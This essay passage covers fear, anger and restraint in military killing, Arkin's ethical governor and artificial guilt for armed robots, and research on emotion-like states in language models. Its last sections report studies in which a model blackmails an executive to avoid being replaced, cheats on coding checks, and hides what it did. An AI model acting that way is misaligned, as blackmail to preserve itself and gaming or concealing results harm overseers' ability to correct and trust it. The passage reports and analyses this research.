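On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military jets also used. Crew members mistook the Airbus for an attacking F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers fired about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first treated the aircraft as a possible threat, and all 290 people on board died.

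The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but men in the control room reported that it was descending towards them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, wrote that "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. His report used the term "scenario fulfilment" for how one officer, after hearing that the aircraft was a fighter, seemed to make every later reading fit that belief. Arkin took his example from this incident.

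The ship's equipment made the mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain showed an aircraft's position but not its altitude. To tell whether it was climbing, an operator had to read a number on a small display, remember it and compare it with the next one. The reported military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground, because an operator had left his receiver set to the range of the airport after the Airbus had flown on. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens.

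The effects of stress and design are therefore hard to separate, because the crew was tense and the information was also easy to misread. An upward arrow beside the aircraft, showing that it was climbing, might have saved the passengers even if the crew had been just as tense. The crew also had reason to expect an attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, so every captain in the Gulf knew that waiting too long to fire could get sailors killed.

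David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate Sides, tracked the same Airbus and correctly concluded that it was no threat. His ship was not in a gunfight, which suggests that the fight affected judgement aboard the Vincennes, though the two captains and crews may have differed in other ways.

To make the decision itself, the computer would have needed a sound rule for interpreting its data as well as the correct altitude. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The British defence ministry's inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar, partly because the criteria for such missiles were too broad. The crew had about a minute to decide and trusted the classification. Fear may have hurried them, but it didn't cause the software's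 mistake.

### A crowd in Najaf and a girl with a radio

On 3 April 2003, Lieutenant Colonel Chris Hughes was leading American soldiers through the Iraqi city of Najaf to meet Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, the country's most influential Shia cleric. Residents thought the Americans had come to seize the Imam Ali shrine, and an angry crowd blocked the street. Hughes told his men to smile, go down on one knee and point their weapons at the ground. The tension eased, and he led his men away without anyone firing.

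Dan Baum, who wrote about the incident in The New Yorker in 2005, asked Hughes where he had learned to do this. Hughes said nobody had prepared him for it. Officers learned to disperse crowds with the wind from a helicopter's rotors or with warning shots. Hughes saw a problem with warning shots because if one fails, the next step is to shoot somebody.

Software that labelled facial expressions could have correctly reported that hundreds of people were angry. It would have been more useful to know that they were afraid for a shrine and that retreating would reassure them. The gesture may also have worked because the crowd could see that the soldiers gave up some of their safety by kneeling. A robot that lowered its gun would risk nothing, so people might not take the movement as a sign of respect. But a robot could have backed away and let the crowd throw stones at it, which a commander would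 hesitate to ask of soldiers.

Later that month, on 28 April, troops of the 82nd Airborne Division fired on a crowd of protesters outside a school in Fallujah. Human Rights Watch's 2003 report *Violent Response* put the deaths at 17. The soldiers said that gunmen in the crowd had fired first, but the organisation's investigators found no convincing evidence of this on the school building. Being able to read a crowd evidently does not guarantee that soldiers will do so.

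Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, gives a different example of restraint in *Army of None* (2018). In 2004 his sniper team was hiding on a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan when a girl of about five or six walked a long loop around them with some goats. The men heard a radio and realised that she was scouting for the Taliban. Fighters came soon afterwards, and the team fought them. When the men later discussed what to do in a similar situation, nobody suggested shooting a child. Scharre argues that shooting the girl would have been lawful, because she was directly participating in hostilities and the law sets no minimum age for that. In his view, a robot that followed the law of war perfectly would have killed her.

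The conclusion holds only for a robot ordered to attack every lawful target. An army could forbid its robots to fire at anyone who looks like a child, but engineers would have to write that rule in advance, which Scharre's team did not need. Even programmers who remembered children might not think of a pregnant woman carrying ammunition, or a confused old man whom fighters had sent ahead to see who would shoot at him.

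Scharre also describes watching a man through his rifle scope who seemed to be talking, perhaps into a radio. When the man began to sing, Scharre decided that he was a goatherd singing to himself, because someone reporting an American patrol's position to the Taliban would not sing it. Scharre needed to know how people behave when they think they are alone, but he did not obviously need emotion to make this judgement. A language model with a good microphone and a translator might have reached the same conclusion.

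### How many deaths are mistakes

Heller cites two estimates of how much civilian harm misidentification causes. The law professor Gregory McNeal attributed 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq to it. Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties for the US military, attributed 50% of civilian casualties in Afghanistan to it. The estimates do not necessarily conflict, because McNeal's also covers Iraq and casualties usually include the wounded.

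Out of every 100 civilians killed, perhaps 50 to 70 died because an attacker mistook them for someone else. A robot's lack of vengefulness would not have saved these people, and pity rarely would have. The other 30 to 50 include bystanders who died in attacks on real targets, so deliberate killings can account for only some of them. On these estimates, the cruelty Arkin wants to remove and the mercy his critics want to keep each affect a minority of deaths.

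Fear and anger can still cause the mistakes. In the Dutch experiment with the shoot-back cannon, fear accounted for about a third of the cases in which frightened officers shot surrendering suspects. If it accounted for the same share of misidentifications in war, removing it would prevent about 17 to 23 of every 100 deaths. That would be a large gain, but war may differ greatly from the experiment, and neither estimate separates frightened attackers from calm ones.

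On 18 January 2005 an American foot patrol in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar saw a car coming towards it at dusk. The soldiers wrongly feared a car bomb and had only seconds to decide. The photographer Chris Hondros, who was with them, described how they fired warning shots and then, when the car kept coming, fired into it. They killed a mother and father who were travelling with six children in the back.

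On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi and nine members of his family, including seven children. American forces had followed his car by drone for about eight hours and mistook the water containers he was loading for explosives. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who reviewed the strike for the Air Force, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, among other errors, but found no negligence. Those responsible may well have been anxious about another attack, because a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport three days earlier. But they made the mistake after hours of watching from a distance, when they were in no immediate danger from the car.

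The estimates also come from American-led wars in which commanders generally wanted to avoid killing civilians. Where commanders accept many civilian deaths or order attacks on civilians, mistakes will cause a smaller share of the deaths.

### Gaza and the machine that worked "coldly"

In the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence officers used software to help choose whom to bomb. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), which draws on interviews with six of these officers, reported that a program of that name marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, just to check that the person was male. The officers knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army usually struck these people at home, often at night with their families around them, because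 they were easier to find there.

Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, since a person approved each strike. But at 20 seconds per name, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, it contained about 3,700 errors, and checking for women would have caught few of them if most of the people wrongly listed were men.

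One of the officers defended the machine in terms close to Arkin's. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which summarises interviews in The Guardian, reports that he trusted it more than a person who might be emotional. He said everyone there, including himself, had lost people on 7 October, and added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

He may have been right that a grieving officer would choose targets badly. But grief and anger could still affect the results through the people who decided how to use the machine. Another officer told The Guardian that superiors had shouted at them for more targets and told them to hit Hamas "no matter what the cost". Fortune (2024) notes that before the war, the army had allowed such assassinations only after a thorough assessment had shown that the target was a senior operative. +972 Magazine's *Why human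 agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* reports that commanders lowered the standard for marking someone as a target and raised the number of civilians whom a strike could kill. If commanders set a standard out of revenge, a program without emotions will still apply it to thousands of people.

The officer's last remark is also ambiguous. The Conversation takes it to mean that the system made it easier to carry out many strikes. If so, the coldness removed some of the reluctance a person might feel when choosing each name himself, and both Arkin's supporters and critics of autonomous weapons could cite the remark.

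The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this account. It told The Guardian that it used no artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the supposed system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. It denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

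Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the army's and the officers' accounts partly consistent and identifies the main dispute as what happened after the machine's initial assessment. The army describes what its directives required, while the officers describe what they did, so both could be telling the truth if officers ignored the directives under pressure. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British research institute RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the army's systems, but it concludes that the tools served speed more than accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

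An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target has even less time for compassion than the users of the American targeting system that Schwarz and Renic described. If he sees only a name and a male face, he learns nothing that might make him hesitate, such as how many children are in the same building.

### Kherson and the operators who could see

The Russian drone operators who attacked civilians in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson had a much better view of their victims. The UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded in *They are hunting us* (2025) that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity. The commission interviewed 91 people from the area, examined more than 300 videos of attacks and established where 124 of them had taken place. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured by drones in two districts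 between June 2024 and 10 March 2025.

The operators sat across the Dnipro river and watched through cameras on small, cheap drones. Most attacks happened in daylight. The drones tracked people walking a dog, cycling to town or waiting for a bus, sometimes over long distances, and dropped explosives on them. Some operators waited to attack until a car had stopped and its passengers were opening the doors. They also bombed ambulances, and as a result a few of the wounded bled to death before help came. Telegram channels linked to the units posted the footage, often with music, and called the operators "hunters".

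The commission found that these attacks followed an organised policy, intended to spread terror and apparently to drive people out. Misidentification cannot explain them, and fear is an unlikely cause, because a person walking a dog on the far bank of a wide river does not threaten a drone operator. Individual operators may have felt hatred or enjoyment, as the tone of the posts suggests, but no interviews with them show what they felt.

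The drone attacks in Kherson are a serious problem for the idea that human control protects civilians. The operators could see that an old man was limping, and they bombed him or others like him anyway. Heller's remark that a drone operator's targets look like smudges on a screen is therefore not always true. Seeing a victim clearly may be necessary for pity, but it was plainly not enough to produce it in these operators.

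The case does not favour robots much, though, because an army with a policy of killing civilians would not program its drones to spare them. It could launch autonomous drones with the order expressed in one of the Telegram posts, "Everything that moves will be destroyed." Such drones would not need to tell people apart, and they would have no human operator who might secretly steer them into a field to spare someone.

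The attacks continued. UN News (2025) reported in October that the commission had extended its findings to more than 300 kilometres of the river's right bank and now counted forcible transfer of the population among the crimes. A year later the commission's chair said that Russian media and public forums were still publishing videos and texts that indicated deliberate attacks (Pitsuriak and Kovalenko, *UN*, 2026). On 26 November 2026 a drone dropped an explosive that killed a 59-year-old man in Komyshany, near Kherson, according to local prosecutors (UA.News, *a Russian drone killed a local resident*, 2026).

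The scale is harder to establish. *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine’s Kherson Oblast* (Mukhina, 2026) reports the regional governor's figure of up to 6,500 drone strikes a week. *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, 2026) reports 6 civilians killed and 105 injured in the region by all weapons in October. That was fewer than in earlier months, perhaps partly because of a local ceasefire. The gap between the strike and casualty figures still suggests that most of the strikes the governor counted hit no civilians, because they missed or were aimed at something else. Across Ukraine, short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380 that month, about 19% of all civilian casualties.

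Russia has accused Ukrainian forces of similar drone attacks on civilians in the part of the region it occupies. The commission could not corroborate this because the Russian authorities did not cooperate or give it access. The lack of a finding against Ukrainian operators therefore does not show that they did nothing wrong.

### Surrendering to a machine

In the same war, people steering robots have spared enemy soldiers. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its ground robots. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025), aerial drones and robots carrying explosives had already hit the Russians' position. When another robot approached the ruined dugout, the survivors surrendered before it could explode.

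Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* adds that the Russians had written their message on cardboard, which the Ukrainians read through a drone's camera. Aerial drones then guided two men to Ukrainian lines. A columnist for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described what appears to be the same operation, but reported 17 prisoners and a robot that broadcast "Surrender or die". Two is more likely, because that figure comes from an account close to the brigade's own statement, and a unit has little reason to understate its success.

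The cardboard sign bears on the dispute between Sparrow and Heller over how soldiers signal surrender. The Ukrainians who saw it understood it without having been told to look for written messages. A robot trained only to recognise raised hands and white flags might have missed it and blown the men up. Software that can read Russian handwriting would probably have interpreted it correctly, but only if someone had thought to instruct the robot to look for such messages.

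Later surrenders involved armed robots. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* describes how a Droid TW-7.62, a tracked vehicle with a machine gun, captured three men. According to 404 Media, President Zelenskyy said in 2026 that ground robots had carried out 22,000 missions in three months. 404 Media also reported that there was already plenty of footage of Russians surrendering to flying drones.

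These cases support Arkin's point about self-preservation better than his point about emotion, because someone watching through a robot's camera can safely check whether a man with his hands up is hiding a grenade. In December 2024, Ukraine's army accused Russian soldiers of shooting five Ukrainians who had come out of a house to surrender (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Ukraine says five soldiers trying to surrender executed by Russian military*, 2024). A robot at the door would have made it safer to take them prisoner, but it would not have helped if the soldiers steering it wanted to kill the prisoners.

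The surrenders are also not evidence that a machine can recognise surrender by itself. People were watching during the Kharkiv operation, and its details do not suggest that software made the decision. The brigade chose which operation to publicise. If a robot's operator overlooked a surrender sign and blew up the men holding it, there might be no survivors to report it, and the unit might have no reason to release the video.

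### What leaves no record

The My Lai massacre almost stayed secret. The Army first announced a victory with 128 enemy dead, although the company had captured only three weapons. The public learned the truth in November 1969, after Ronald Ridenhour, a former soldier, wrote to members of Congress and the journalist Seymour Hersh tracked down Calley. Soon after the massacre, Thompson received a medal for saving a child from "intense crossfire". The crossfire was invented, and he threw the citation away. The Army did not honour him for what he had really done until 1998.

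If an event of that size could stay hidden for a year and a half, smaller crimes and rescues must often have stayed hidden for good. Cases also become famous because they are extreme. They show that fear can help cause a massacre, that anger can help stop one, and that people can kill civilians they see clearly, but they don't show how often any of this happens.

Routine restraint is the conduct least likely to be recorded. In 2010, Al Jazeera and other news organisations analysed leaked American military logs from Iraq and found that soldiers had killed almost 700 civilians who came too close to checkpoints, patrols or convoys. The logs record shots and deaths, but a guard who waits two more seconds and sees a car brake has nothing to report. If guards at one checkpoint hold fire on 50 alarming cars and shoot at one, killing a family, the archive will contain only the killing. Records can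 also hide failures, because a soldier who shoots a farmer in a rage can report that he killed an insurgent.

Remote-controlled robots could help to fill this gap. Their cameras can record what the operator saw and whether he fired. An army that kept this footage and let outsiders study it could count how often operators hold their fire and compare that figure with any machine's.

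## Machines given artificial emotion

Arkin designed software to keep an armed robot within the law without using emotion, and then added an artificial form of guilt. More recently, researchers have found emotion-like states in a language model that no engineer set out to put there. The artificial guilt can only reduce the force a robot uses, but the states in the language model can make its behaviour better or worse.

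### A robot that checks rules

The ethical governor sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, explain that the name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits. Before the robot can fire, the governor turns sensor data, maps and orders into logical statements, for example that the target is inside an approved zone or close to a hospital. It then runs through these checks:

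1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty? If not, it holds fire and can move or look again to become surer.
2. Would the attack break any prohibition in the law of war or the rules of engagement? A single breach blocks it. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies him as hors de combat and asks soldiers to take him prisoner.
3. Do the rules of engagement oblige the robot to attack? If they merely allow it, the robot holds fire.
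4. Can the robot keep the harm to civilians proportionate? The governor searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to bystanders. The more important the target, the more harm it accepts.

If the attack passes every check, the governor lets the robot fire. If the attack breaks a prohibition, the governor blocks it and reports the reason to the operator. The third check is stricter than the law. A robot whose orders did not oblige it to shoot lone soldiers would not have shot the German in the sun at Anzio, even though it felt no pity for him.

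In one simulation, a drone searches approved zones for enemy soldiers and vehicles. It finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral, and its control software proposes an attack, as it does for every enemy it identifies. But the governor has a rule against attacking targets near cultural landmarks, and it classifies the cemetery as one. The governor blocks the attack and reports the reason to the commander.

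To do this, the governor needed a map showing the cemetery, not an understanding of grief. If the soldiers had buried their friend in an open field, this rule would not have protected them.

The cemetery case is also easy because the drone already has the information that the mourners are enemy soldiers. Arkin and colleagues state that they assume a robot can identify targets accurately and estimate its own uncertainty. They considered this beyond the technology of the time in most situations, but believed that machines would eventually do it better than people. Arkin also listed software that can tell combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" still to solve.

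At the checkpoint, that assumption treats most of the problem as already solved. Suppose the robot's recognition software wrongly reports that the driver is almost certainly a bomber. The governor finds no hospital or mosque nearby, confirms that the robot has orders to defend the barrier, chooses a machine gun over a missile to protect the pedestrians, and lets the robot kill the driver. The governor has worked as designed, but it cannot correct a mistaken identification.

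### Why Arkin added guilt

Arkin objected to emotion in soldiers mainly because fear and anger can lead them to use too much force, but guilt usually leads them to use less. Arkin and colleagues chose guilt from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's list of moral emotions, which also includes anger, contempt, shame, compassion and gratitude. They chose it because the governor relies on predictions that may turn out wrong, and they wanted the robot to change its behaviour when one did. Guilt gives someone a reason to act differently next time because it is about a particular act, unlike shame, which is about being a bad person.

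In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin complained that most research on machine ethics had ignored moral emotions. He cited work suggesting that a machine might need emotion at some level to be truly ethical, though he acknowledged that not everyone agreed.

*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the project's final report to the US Army, describes an online survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and members of the public. Three-quarters of respondents opposed anger in a military robot, while 59% thought sympathy would be beneficial and 49% thought guilt would be. The typical respondent was a Western man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the survey is a poor guide to public opinion. It also cannot show whether guilt would make a robot safer.

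Sympathy was more popular than guilt, but Arkin did not build it. He and his colleagues said psychologists had produced few models of compassion for engineers to copy. They also argued that a robot that strictly obeyed the law of war would already show compassion, because the law contains a good deal of it. The law protects the wounded, but obeying it would not always save the farmhand beside the mortar.

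### How the robot computes guilt

Arkin and Patrick Ulam presented the ethical adaptor in 2009. After each attack, the robot estimates the damage from its own sensors, reports by soldiers on the ground and other intelligence. It then compares this with what the governor predicted before the attack. Guilt rises if

d_i − d̂_i > t_i

where d_i is the actual damage of type i, d̂_i is the predicted damage and t_i is the size of error the designers are willing to overlook. The types are noncombatant casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian buildings. If t_i is zero for noncombatant casualties, one more casualty than predicted is enough. Criticism from an operator can raise the value too.

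To decide how much guilt to add, Arkin and Ulam adapted a model of human guilt by the psychologists Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck:

logit(P_ij) = a_j(β_j − θ_i), where β_j = Σ σ_k β_jk + τ

The logit of a probability P is ln[P / (1 − P)], the natural logarithm of the odds. If the right-hand side comes to 0, the person has a 50% chance of feeling guilty, and if it comes to 2, the chance is about 88%. The robot does not need a probability, so Arkin and Ulam dropped the logit and used the right-hand side as the amount of guilt:

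Guilt_ij = a_j(β_j − θ_i)

| Symbol | In the model of people | In the robot |
|---|---|---|
| i, j | A person and a situation | A robot and an attack |
| P_ij | The probability that person i feels guilty in situation j | Not used |
| β_j | How strongly the situation tends to cause guilt | A total score for the harm done |
| θ_i | The person's guilt threshold, which is higher in people who seldom feel guilty | A threshold for the robot, fixed before the mission |
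| a_j | A weight for the situation | 1, 0.75 or 0.5 for a mission of low, medium or high military necessity |
| β_jk | The amount of component k in the situation | The amount of one of four kinds of harm |
| σ_k | The weight of component k | The weight of that kind of harm |
| τ | An additive scaling factor | A value that depends on input from the operator |

The Σ means that the robot multiplies each of the four kinds of harm by its weight and adds up the results. It then adds this sum to the guilt it already has. Its guilt cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

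The robot loses the use of its weapons in stages as its guilt rises. The designers group the weapons by destructiveness and give each group a guilt threshold, lowest for the most destructive. When the robot's total guilt passes a group's threshold, the adaptor switches off those weapons for the rest of the mission. At a maximum value, it switches off all weapons, and the robot can then only do work such as reconnaissance until people have reviewed what happened or an operator overrides the adaptor and takes responsibility.

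### One simulated mission

Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the adaptor with a simulated robot helicopter that carried guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and an automatic cannon. They set the maximum guilt at 100 and the mission's importance at medium, so a_j was 0.75. The helicopter bombed an enemy unit after predicting that no civilians would die and no civilian building would suffer excessive damage. Soldiers on the ground then found two dead noncombatants, and the robot detected a badly damaged building.

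| Harm | Amount | Weight | Guilt after multiplying by 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | 0 | ∞ | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed | 1 | 50 | 37.5 |
| Building damage beyond what the target's importance allowed | 1 | 25 | 18.75 |
| Total | | | 57.75 |

Each 1 in the table means that the robot had underestimated the harm by one step on a scale, not that one person or building was involved. The calculation leaves out θ_i and τ, which has the same effect as setting both to zero. It also treats zero friendly casualties multiplied by infinity as zero, although that product is normally undefined. The weight is infinite so that a single friendly casualty disarms the robot at once.

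The total of 57.75 was above the threshold for bombs, so the helicopter had to use missiles against its next target. That attack also killed or injured more noncombatants than predicted. Guilt reached the maximum, and the adaptor switched off all remaining weapons.

The weights make the robot respond far more to surprise than to death. The two casualties added only 1.5 points of guilt, while the errors in prediction added 56.25. If the robot had instead predicted 20 civilian deaths, judged them proportionate and caused exactly 20, comparing the prediction with the result would have added no guilt. Even if the robot counted each death at the ordinary weight, it would gain only 15 points. A person might feel worse about causing 20 deaths he expected than two he didn't.

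The result also depends on the mission's importance. The same bombing would add 77 points on a low-importance mission but only 38.5 on a high-importance one. If each further attack did the same damage, the robot would lose all its weapons after two attacks on the low-importance mission and after three on the high-importance one. A soldier might similarly tell himself that the mission mattered too much to worry about the dead.

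Arkin and colleagues stressed that they had chosen all these numbers arbitrarily and that nobody should use them on a real mission. Other weights would remove some of the oddities. The simulation shows that the software can withdraw weapons as designed, but not how many civilians it would save.

### Guilt that comes too late

In *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, LaGrandeur (2015) objected that software of this kind starts working only after the robot has committed an atrocity. Arkin admitted this, but replied that the machine could learn to avoid similar situations. LaGrandeur answered that few situations in battle are identical, and asked how many atrocities a robot would have to commit to have enough examples to learn from.

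This is a good objection to the learning, which was also the least finished part of the design. Arkin and colleagues planned for people to review each mission and add new prohibitions, but had not yet built that component. The objection is weaker against the withdrawal of weapons, because a helicopter that has lost its bombs cannot bomb anyone, even if the next situation is unlike the last. Arkin and colleagues argued that being able to give up weapons after an unexpected result is better than having no such mechanism.

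Still, the two simulated civilians died before the robot's artificial guilt took effect. Human guilt can work earlier, because a guard may hold his fire when he imagines how he would feel after shooting a child. Engineers could copy some of this by having the robot calculate, before an attack, how much guilt would result if its casualty prediction proved wrong. If the robot predicted no deaths but there was a one-in-five chance of killing ten people, that risk would count against the attack. The governor already does part of this when it searches for the least harmful weapon.

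A more serious problem is that the adaptor needs accurate information about civilian deaths. In the simulation, nearby soldiers supplied this. After the drone strike in Kabul that killed Zemari Ahmadi and his family, American officials believed for weeks that they had hit a man with explosives. An adaptor using their reports would have recorded no guilt for killing him. The governor and the adaptor share a weakness, because software that mistakes a civilian for a fighter before an attack may well make the same mistake afterwards.

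### Is a number an emotion?

The adaptor works much like penalty points on a driving licence. Each offence adds points, and a driver who reaches a certain total is banned, whether or not he feels sorry. On this view, calling the adaptor's total "guilt" makes the software sound more like a conscience than it is.

Arkin and colleagues say in a footnote that guilt refers to the value of a variable that can change the robot's behaviour, and they did not claim that the robot feels anything. Arkin has also written that most roboticists ask what emotions, "however defined", allow a robot to do that it could not do without them. By that practical standard, whether the variable is called guilt matters little if the adaptor makes the robot more careful.

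The variable only just fits the definition of a functional emotion. Guilt also makes people worry about what they did and want to make up for it, and Smits and De Boeck included both effects in their account. A guilty soldier might bandage the people he has wounded or visit their families. The adaptor only takes weapons away, and its guilt neither fades nor leads to an apology.

LaGrandeur also criticised a proposal to reduce guilt to a true-or-false value. This criticism does not apply to the adaptor, because its guilt rises by degrees. LaGrandeur also worried that a machine with real degrees of guilt might suffer, which would be a separate moral problem. However, the adaptor's guilt total of 57.75 in a simulated helicopter gives no reason to think that the machine suffers.

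Arkin's later plans for moral emotions were mostly about civilian robots. He hoped to add compassion, empathy, sympathy and remorse to machines that care for children or old people. In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) described a three-year project, funded by the US National Science Foundation, on how a robot could choose between ethical theories that recommend different actions.

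### Emotion concepts that nobody designed

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Keeping track of a character's fear helps the model predict what that character will do next. Companies then train the model to play an assistant, and what it learned about characters in stories may also affect how the assistant behaves.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for internal states associated with emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" or "desperate", without using the word itself. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity on the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed patterns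 common in neutral text. The result was an *emotion vector*, a pattern of activity associated with that emotion.

The vectors responded to meaning as well as to particular words. When the researchers changed only the number of milligrams in a message about somebody having taken a painkiller, the vectors' activity differed between safe and dangerous doses.

To find out whether the vectors affected behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened or weakened them while the model worked. In one test, the model played Alex, an email assistant at an imaginary company. Alex learned that a new system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model blackmailed the executive.

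| Change to the model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Stronger "desperate" vector | 72% |
| Weaker "desperate" vector | 0% |
| Stronger "calm" vector | 0% |
| Weaker "calm" vector | 66% |

These changes were small, about 5% of the usual strength of the model's internal activity. In another test, the model had to write programs that could not pass their checks without cheating. Cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the "desperate" vector went from much weaker to much stronger.

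So far this favours Arkin's view of emotion, since calm made the model behave better, but the other vectors complicate it. Making the model less nervous increased blackmail, and the model wrote confident moral justifications for it. Nervousness may have restrained the model, as dread of killing is supposed to restrain soldiers. A little anger increased blackmail, but a lot reduced it, because the model told the whole company about the affair and could no longer use it to threaten the executive. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the results do not divide neatly into pleasant emotions that helped and unpleasant ones that hurt.

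The model had no weapon, so the results may not apply to decisions about shooting. The researchers also ran the blackmail test on an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the finished one recognised too easily that it was in a test. But the experiments are better evidence of cause than the Army's survey of angry soldiers, since the researchers changed one internal state and observed the effect.

The states also differ from a soldier's emotions in how long they last. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors tracked whatever emotion was relevant to the current text, and found no lasting mood. A guard whose friend died in a bombing yesterday is still grieving today, but a model would be affected only if the bombing appeared in the text it was working from. A military system might well keep a log of recent attacks, because a robot at a checkpoint needs to know about them, but engineers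 could choose what the log contained.

### Emotions or situations?

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the vectors may represent the kind of situation a language model is in, such as having few options left or being watched, rather than emotions. People describe these situations in emotional words, so a search for emotions would find traces of the situations. On this account, a robot at the barrier might represent an armed guard with a few seconds left, without anything like fear. It might then fire because stories about such guards often continue with a shot.

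Making the model calmer should make it safer if something like desperation drives the behaviour. If the situation drives it instead, extra calm might change the tone of what the model writes but not what it does.

Peiris relies mainly on tests that Anthropic published with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Desperation rose before that model cheated on tasks, which suggests that negative emotion is dangerous. But in other tests, strengthening positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and strengthening negative ones made them rarer. Strengthening perfectionism, a personality trait, had much the same effect as strengthening paranoia, which is easier to explain if both make the model act as if its situation calls for care.

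Some of Peiris's other evidence is weaker. When Mythos Preview presented a false mathematical proof, the vectors for hope and satisfaction rose, and Peiris finds this odd because the model had achieved nothing. But people are often pleased with wrong answers, because their feelings depend on what they believe. Peiris also points out that when researchers strengthened Sonnet 4.5's "desperate" vector, the model cheated without sounding desperate, but a desperate person can sound composed too.

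Peiris proposes checking the emotion vectors in episodes where Mythos Preview hid what it had done. Anthropic analysed these episodes with other tools but did not report the vectors' activity. If the vectors were flat while the model was planning to conceal something, watching for extreme emotion would miss some of the most dangerous behaviour.

### Frightening words and moral judgements

Ordinary text can also put a model into something like an emotional state. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a study in which Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a 20-question anxiety questionnaire designed for people. After the model read an account of a traumatic event, such as a car accident or a military ambush, its average score rose from about 31 to about 68 on a scale from 20 to 80, which is in the range that indicates high anxiety. Relaxation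 exercises then lowered the score to about 44.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* questions whether such scores reveal a state inside the model. GPT-4 had been trained on a great deal of text about how people feel after an ambush, so it could have answered the questionnaire as a traumatised person would without anything else about it changing. For the checkpoint, it matters more whether the frightening text alters other decisions. *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023) found that frightening text raised older models' anxiety scores and could also make their answers more biased.

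In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 4,678 everyday dilemmas from an internet forum and wrote versions of each with a single emotion added. For example, "buying a purebred puppy" became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy" in one version, while another began with "Feeling remorse". Seven language models then rated how acceptable each act was, from 1 to 7.

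Positive emotions generally led models to rate acts as more acceptable, and negative emotions led them to rate acts as less acceptable. Ratings from the most sensitive model, the small Qwen-3-8B, rose by an average of 1.21 points or fell by 1.15. Those from GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash moved much less. Some emotions had the opposite effect. Remorse, for example, could make an act seem more acceptable. On a second set of 1,008 claims about what people deserve, adding an emotion led models to rate unreasonable claims above reasonable ones in up to 20% of cases. Human raters showed no such systematic shift.

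The emotion in these sentences belonged to the person describing the act, not to the model. Emotion in soldiers' reports could affect a robot in a similar way. "A white car is approaching fast" and "Terrified, we see a white car approaching fast" describe the same car, but a model might judge the driver differently. That would not always be a mistake, since the soldiers may be terrified because they have noticed something. But in the experiment, the models' judgements shifted even though nothing explained the emotion, and they shifted more in the smaller models, which a robot could more easily carry.

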